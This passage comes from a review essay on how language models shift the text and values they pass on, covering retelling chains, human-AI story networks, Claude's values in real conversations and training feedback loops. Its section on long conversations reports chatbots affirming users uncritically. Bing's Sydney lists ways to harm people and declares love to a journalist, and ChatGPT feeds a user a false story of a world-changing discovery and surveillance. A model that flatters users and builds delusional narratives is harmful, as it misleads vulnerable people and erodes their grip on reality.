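If *s* lies between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed point at *I*/(1 − *s*), the attractor's position. Its strength is 1 − *s*. In an invented example, positivity runs from −1 to 1, *I* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.2. The attractor lies at 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and has a strength of 0.8. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 ends at 0.3, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.58. Another 50 steps would bring them to 0.46 and about 0.52.

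Attraction was strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, and it quickly fell almost to zero. GPT-3.5's texts became shorter on average, while GPT-4o mini's became longer. The first step also predicted later ones poorly. When models were asked to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's first versions were less toxic than the small Llama 3 model's, but after nine steps the Llama texts were much less toxic.

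The word "attractor" implies more convergence than the method can detect. If the final scores were widely scattered and unrelated to the starting scores, *s* would be 0 and the strength would be 1, even though the texts had not converged. With the two Llama models, positivity scores split into two clusters. Two texts can also be equally polite, cheerful and long while one defends arranged marriage and the other attacks it. The study is good evidence that models' habits gradually replace the properties of the original text, especially when the instruction lets them depart from it, but it did not measure values.

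### A hundred retellings by a newer model

Companies have long since replaced the models in both studies. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, February 2026) reported much longer chains with Gemini 3.0 Flash. At each step, a fresh copy of the model had to share "the important parts" of a text with the next AI agent. After 100 steps, a last copy rewrote the result for a human reader. The researchers ran 100 chains for each text.

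A 195-word news article about library renovations shrank to about 50 words. Of the 26 details the researchers tracked, an average of 8.8 remained, and most losses came in the first 20 steps. The city's name always remained, while quotations and hedges such as "likely to increase" tended to disappear within three steps.

Another experiment suggests that confidence converges on a middle level, although the loss of hedges might be expected to make every claim sound more certain. Ten texts made the same claims about artificial sweeteners, with confidence ranging from "speculative" to "mathematical fact". On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, they started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4.

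Disagreement also tended to disappear. A text on data privacy began with three points of view, and on average fewer than one was recognisable at the end. The final versions read more like a list of principles than a dispute between people. They showed little sign of a political slant, since arguments for and against two policies survived about equally well. Arguments that the researchers classed as persuasive survived better than weak ones, but mainly when both kinds appeared in the same text.

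In Ghafouri and Ferrara's study, when the starting text was an anxious post about changing jobs, 96% of the versions were still mainly anxious after 100 steps, and 94% of the angry ones were still angry. When the model then rewrote them for a person, the figures fell to 27% and 59%, and most of the posts that changed became hopeful. A single instruction to address a human had changed the posts more than 100 retellings between machines. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect, but did not test, that training for helpfulness has taught the model to sound positive with people. These results are compatible with the seemingly opposite ones from 2023, because a summary can keep every unpleasant event and still end on a cheerful note.

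In each experiment, about 200 people also read either the original or the retold texts. Readers of the original library article answered 81% of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for readers of the retold one, mainly because the retold version no longer contained some of the answers. But support for the renovations did not differ reliably between the two groups, nor did support for inviting a controversial speaker to a university in another experiment.

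Readers found the retold sweetener texts more credible than the originals, which the researchers regard as a danger. But those originals were deliberately extreme, so almost any rewrite in a normal tone would probably have been more credible. The study also has no human chains to compare with the model's. A chain of a hundred people retelling a news article from memory might well lose more than two thirds of its details.

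### Chains that mix people and models

In real life, people and models take turns. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) arranged 879 people and many copies of GPT-4o in grids of 25 places. Over 25 rounds, each participant chose a story from a neighbouring place, elaborated on it and passed it on. Every grid began with the same few sentences, in which John can't find his door key because his cat is playing with it inside.

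In the grids with only people, the final stories were still about John, the cat and the keys. In the AI-only grids, GPT-4o soon dropped all three and drifted towards dreams, the universe and things "celestial". This drift is closer to a thematic attractor than anything in the telephone-game study. The stories in the AI-only grids were the most varied at first but became less so. Those in the mixed grids started out less varied but ended up the most varied, apparently because people preserved parts of the story while GPT-4o kept adding new ones.

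*Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, a larger experiment with 1,363 people and 7,865 AI participants, found the same decline in AI-only networks. People also wrote more varied stories in mixed human–AI networks than in human-only ones. Combining different models, such as GPT and Claude, provided some of the same benefit.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that people wrote more varied stories than GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023. Each story went through a plan, a draft and two rounds of comments and revision, with a different person or a fresh copy of the model at each stage. The researchers scored variety as one minus the average similarity between stories written from the same prompt. All-human chains averaged 0.53 and all-AI chains 0.19, although readers rated the AI stories as more creative.

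These results probably differ from those of the grids because of the starting point. People who all start from the story of John and his cat, and stay faithful to it, end up with similar versions. When they get only a prompt, they invent different things, while the model repeats itself. One prompt led to stories about an AI becoming conscious. Two separate AI chains each produced a researcher for whom the conscious machine makes up for the loss of his daughter. Of two human chains, one described the awakening as a happy experience and the other was about scientists who feared it.

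One person in an otherwise automated chain could restore some variety, depending on the person's job. The final stories scored 0.40 for variety when people revised, 0.36 when a person wrote the plan, 0.28 when a person wrote the draft and 0.21 when people only commented. Later AI revisions removed some of the added variety, about 0.08 after a human draft and 0.04 after a human plan. Revision also reduced variety in the all-human chains, by 0.11, so some of the loss comes from editing itself, whether by a person or an AI. In one all-human chain, the draft was about a young man asleep on a bench, which had little to do with the prompt, and the next person turned him into an AI waking up.

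### Claude's values in real conversations

Every participant in these experiments had an assigned task. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examines which values a chatbot expresses when people bring their own requests. It analyses conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. According to Anthropic, a system first removed private information from 700,000 conversations. Language models then summarised them and extracted the values that Claude's replies expressed. AI News' *How does AI judge?* reports that the conversations came from one week in February 2025 and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote most of the replies.

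The analysis identified 3,307 values. Most of the common ones, such as helpfulness, professionalism and clarity, are what one would expect of a service. Others depended on the subject. Claude tended to stress healthy boundaries when people asked about relationships, historical accuracy when they asked about disputed events, and human agency when they asked about the governance of AI.

Huang and colleagues also classified how Claude responded to the values users expressed, including whether it supported, reframed or resisted them. When it was supportive, it mirrored the user's value about 20% of the time. It strongly resisted in 3.0% of conversations. These figures can't show whether Claude is too agreeable, because mirroring can be appropriate, such as when a user asks for a clear covering letter and Claude writes one. A better test would look only at conversations in which a thoughtful adviser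 would have disagreed.

Anthropic chose the labels used to classify its own product, and an outsider might call some of what its system records as "helpfulness" deference. The language models that classified the conversations may also have the same standard for a good answer as Claude, and because the conversations are private, other researchers can't relabel them and compare. The study has no human text to compare with the replies, so it can't test for reproduction or amplification, and it didn't measure whether users adopted any of the values. It is still the best evidence of how Claude's values vary across ordinary requests, which questionnaires can't show.

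Anthropic has since repeated the exercise with three newer models, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It merged the 3,307 values into 339 and arranged groups of them along axes. The more a reply expressed values at one end of an axis, such as warmth, the less it tended to express those at the other, such as rigour. The sample of 309,815 conversations drew equally on 20 languages, which makes it suitable for comparing them. But Claude's users don't use these languages equally often, so the sample doesn't represent what they typically see.

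### Favourite words

Chatbots also leave traces in public language. They overuse certain words, most famously "delve", which became much more common in scientific abstracts after the release of ChatGPT. Researchers have reported a similar rise in recorded talks. The talks are somewhat better evidence that people have picked up the word themselves, since a chatbot may simply have edited the abstracts. But some speakers read from a script that a chatbot helped write.

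A change in vocabulary is weak evidence of a change in values. A biologist who writes "delves into" instead of "examines" makes the same claim about a protein, and someone can use a chatbot's phrases to argue against what it recommends. Word counts could be better evidence about values if researchers chose words that express a judgement, for example by checking whether articles about caring for elderly parents use "boundaries" more often and "duty" less often over time. They would still have to separate the influence of chatbots from changes that were already under way, and ask the writers what they believe.

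### How a long conversation builds a story

Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026), in *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, used literary close reading to study published excerpts from conversations in which one person talked to a chatbot for days. Word counts and one-week samples can miss what happens in such conversations. They describe a pattern called *affirmative narration*, in which the chatbot accepts whatever the user offers, builds on it and confirms it again. In doing so, it draws on familiar plots that give both the user and the chatbot a role. Improvising actors follow a similar rule, "yes, and", but they also create tension by resisting one another.

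In February 2023, the journalist Kevin Roose talked with Microsoft's Bing chatbot for two hours. It first described itself as software. After he asked several questions about its feelings and wishes, its replies became emotional and almost childlike. After Roose suggested that its makers feared it would betray them, it listed ways it could harm people. After he wrote that he trusted and liked it, it said that it was called Sydney and loved him. When he asked for help buying a rake, it went back to sounding like a search engine.

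A chatbot can affirm a user's assumption without having a hidden personality, because the assumption in the user's question becomes part of the text that the model continues. But affirmation does not easily explain why the chatbot kept returning to love when Roose tried to change the subject. It was continuing the established story even though he no longer wanted it.

The second case is Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter who spent three weeks in May 2025 discussing mathematics with ChatGPT. He came to believe that he had discovered a new framework, which they called Chronoarithmics. Each time he had doubts, ChatGPT supplied a plot that explained them away:

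| Brooks's doubt | ChatGPT's reply | Familiar plot |
|---|---|---|
| He had not finished high school | Formal education "often teaches people what to think, not how to think", with Faraday and Leonardo among the examples | The lone inventor |
| He wanted proof that the idea had a use | Simulations supposedly showed that it could break standard encryption, and he must warn people | The techno-thriller |
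| The agencies he warned did not answer | A security agency was probably watching him | The conspiracy |

Brooks finally asked Gemini, which replied that he had seen how convincingly a language model can produce a false narrative. ChatGPT then wrote that much of what it had built with Brooks was "simulated".

Such cases show that a chatbot can develop a user's idea into a story that explains away every objection. They can't show how often this happens, because they became known through their bad outcomes. Brooks now runs a campaign for responsible use of chatbots, and Roine and colleagues acknowledge that he probably selected the passages he made public. They also discuss excerpts from lawsuits over the suicides of several ChatGPT users. Lawyers chose those excerpts to support their case. The article takes no position on whether ChatGPT caused the deaths, and none of these cases can show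 what would have happened without the chatbot.

The article argues, less carefully, that training to maximise engagement taught chatbots to use such plots, but a transcript can't show what a developer trained for. Training on ratings from people who prefer agreeable answers could produce the same behaviour, and so could a model simply continuing the text. A random sample of long conversations would help establish how common the pattern is, provided the analysis followed each user over weeks instead of summarising each conversation separately.

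### Model text as training text

In the Gemini chains, the text changed while the model stayed the same. A different loop begins when people publish a chatbot's output and developers train new models on it. In USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, the psychologist Morteza Dehghani says that this cycle "reinforces itself", and his colleagues warn that it could narrow the range of ideas and traditions people encounter. The article describes an opinion piece that reviews other research, and does not measure the loop.

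How much a slant grows depends on how much of the training text comes from models. Suppose that 60% of human text takes view A, and that every model expresses view A 20 percentage points more often than its training text does. The first model, trained only on human text, expresses view A 80% of the time. If its output makes up a tenth of the next training set, view A's share there is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 80, or 62%, and later rounds raise it only to about 62.2%. If models write half of each training set, the share rises to 70%, then 75%, and approaches 80%, where models would express only view A. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that people's own writing never changes. It shows that a slant can feed back into training without growing indefinitely, and that a steady supply of human text limits it.

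Some text written by models certainly ends up in the training data of other models. Small models learned a neutral tone from the WildChat collection, which consists of another chatbot's replies. A less deliberate example is Sydney, the persona that declared its love to Roose. Microsoft suppressed it within weeks, but by then its messages had spread through newspapers, blogs and social media.

Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, compiled a collection of texts to study how later models interpret it. They asked 12 models for fairy tales about two animals, each tale with a hidden meaning, such as the coexistence of humans and AI or the model's own "situation". Each model wrote under three conditions: with no instructions about its identity, with the leaked original Bing instructions, and with only the words "You are Sydney". The collection covers six topics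 and 21 pairs of animals and contains 4,536 texts, including some refusals.

The three-word instruction matters most for the loop because it doesn't describe Sydney. Anything Sydney-like in the result must come from what the model has already learned, or from chance. The original Sydney was known for repeating nearly identical phrases, and Milička and Bednářová found the same habit in a fable that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote under this instruction. In the fable, a turtle and a hedgehog take turns confessing in short parallel sentences ("I'm confused. I'm afraid."). The researchers attribute the original habit to a faulty sampling method that newer models don't use. If they are right, Claude was imitating text it had read, where the repetition came from a technical fault.

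That example is striking, but it is only one fable, and parallel sentences are common in fairy tales. The researchers assert that Sydney's texts entered the training data of later models. This is very likely, because people shared the texts widely, but the researchers didn't trace any of them in a training set. Their collection allows a better test because it includes models trained after the episode as well as versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the model families from which Microsoft could have built Sydney. If the persona spread through web text, the instruction "You are Sydney" should change the newer models' fables much more than the older ones'. Testing an instruction with an unrelated name, such as "You are Amanda", would show how much of the change comes from giving the model any name.
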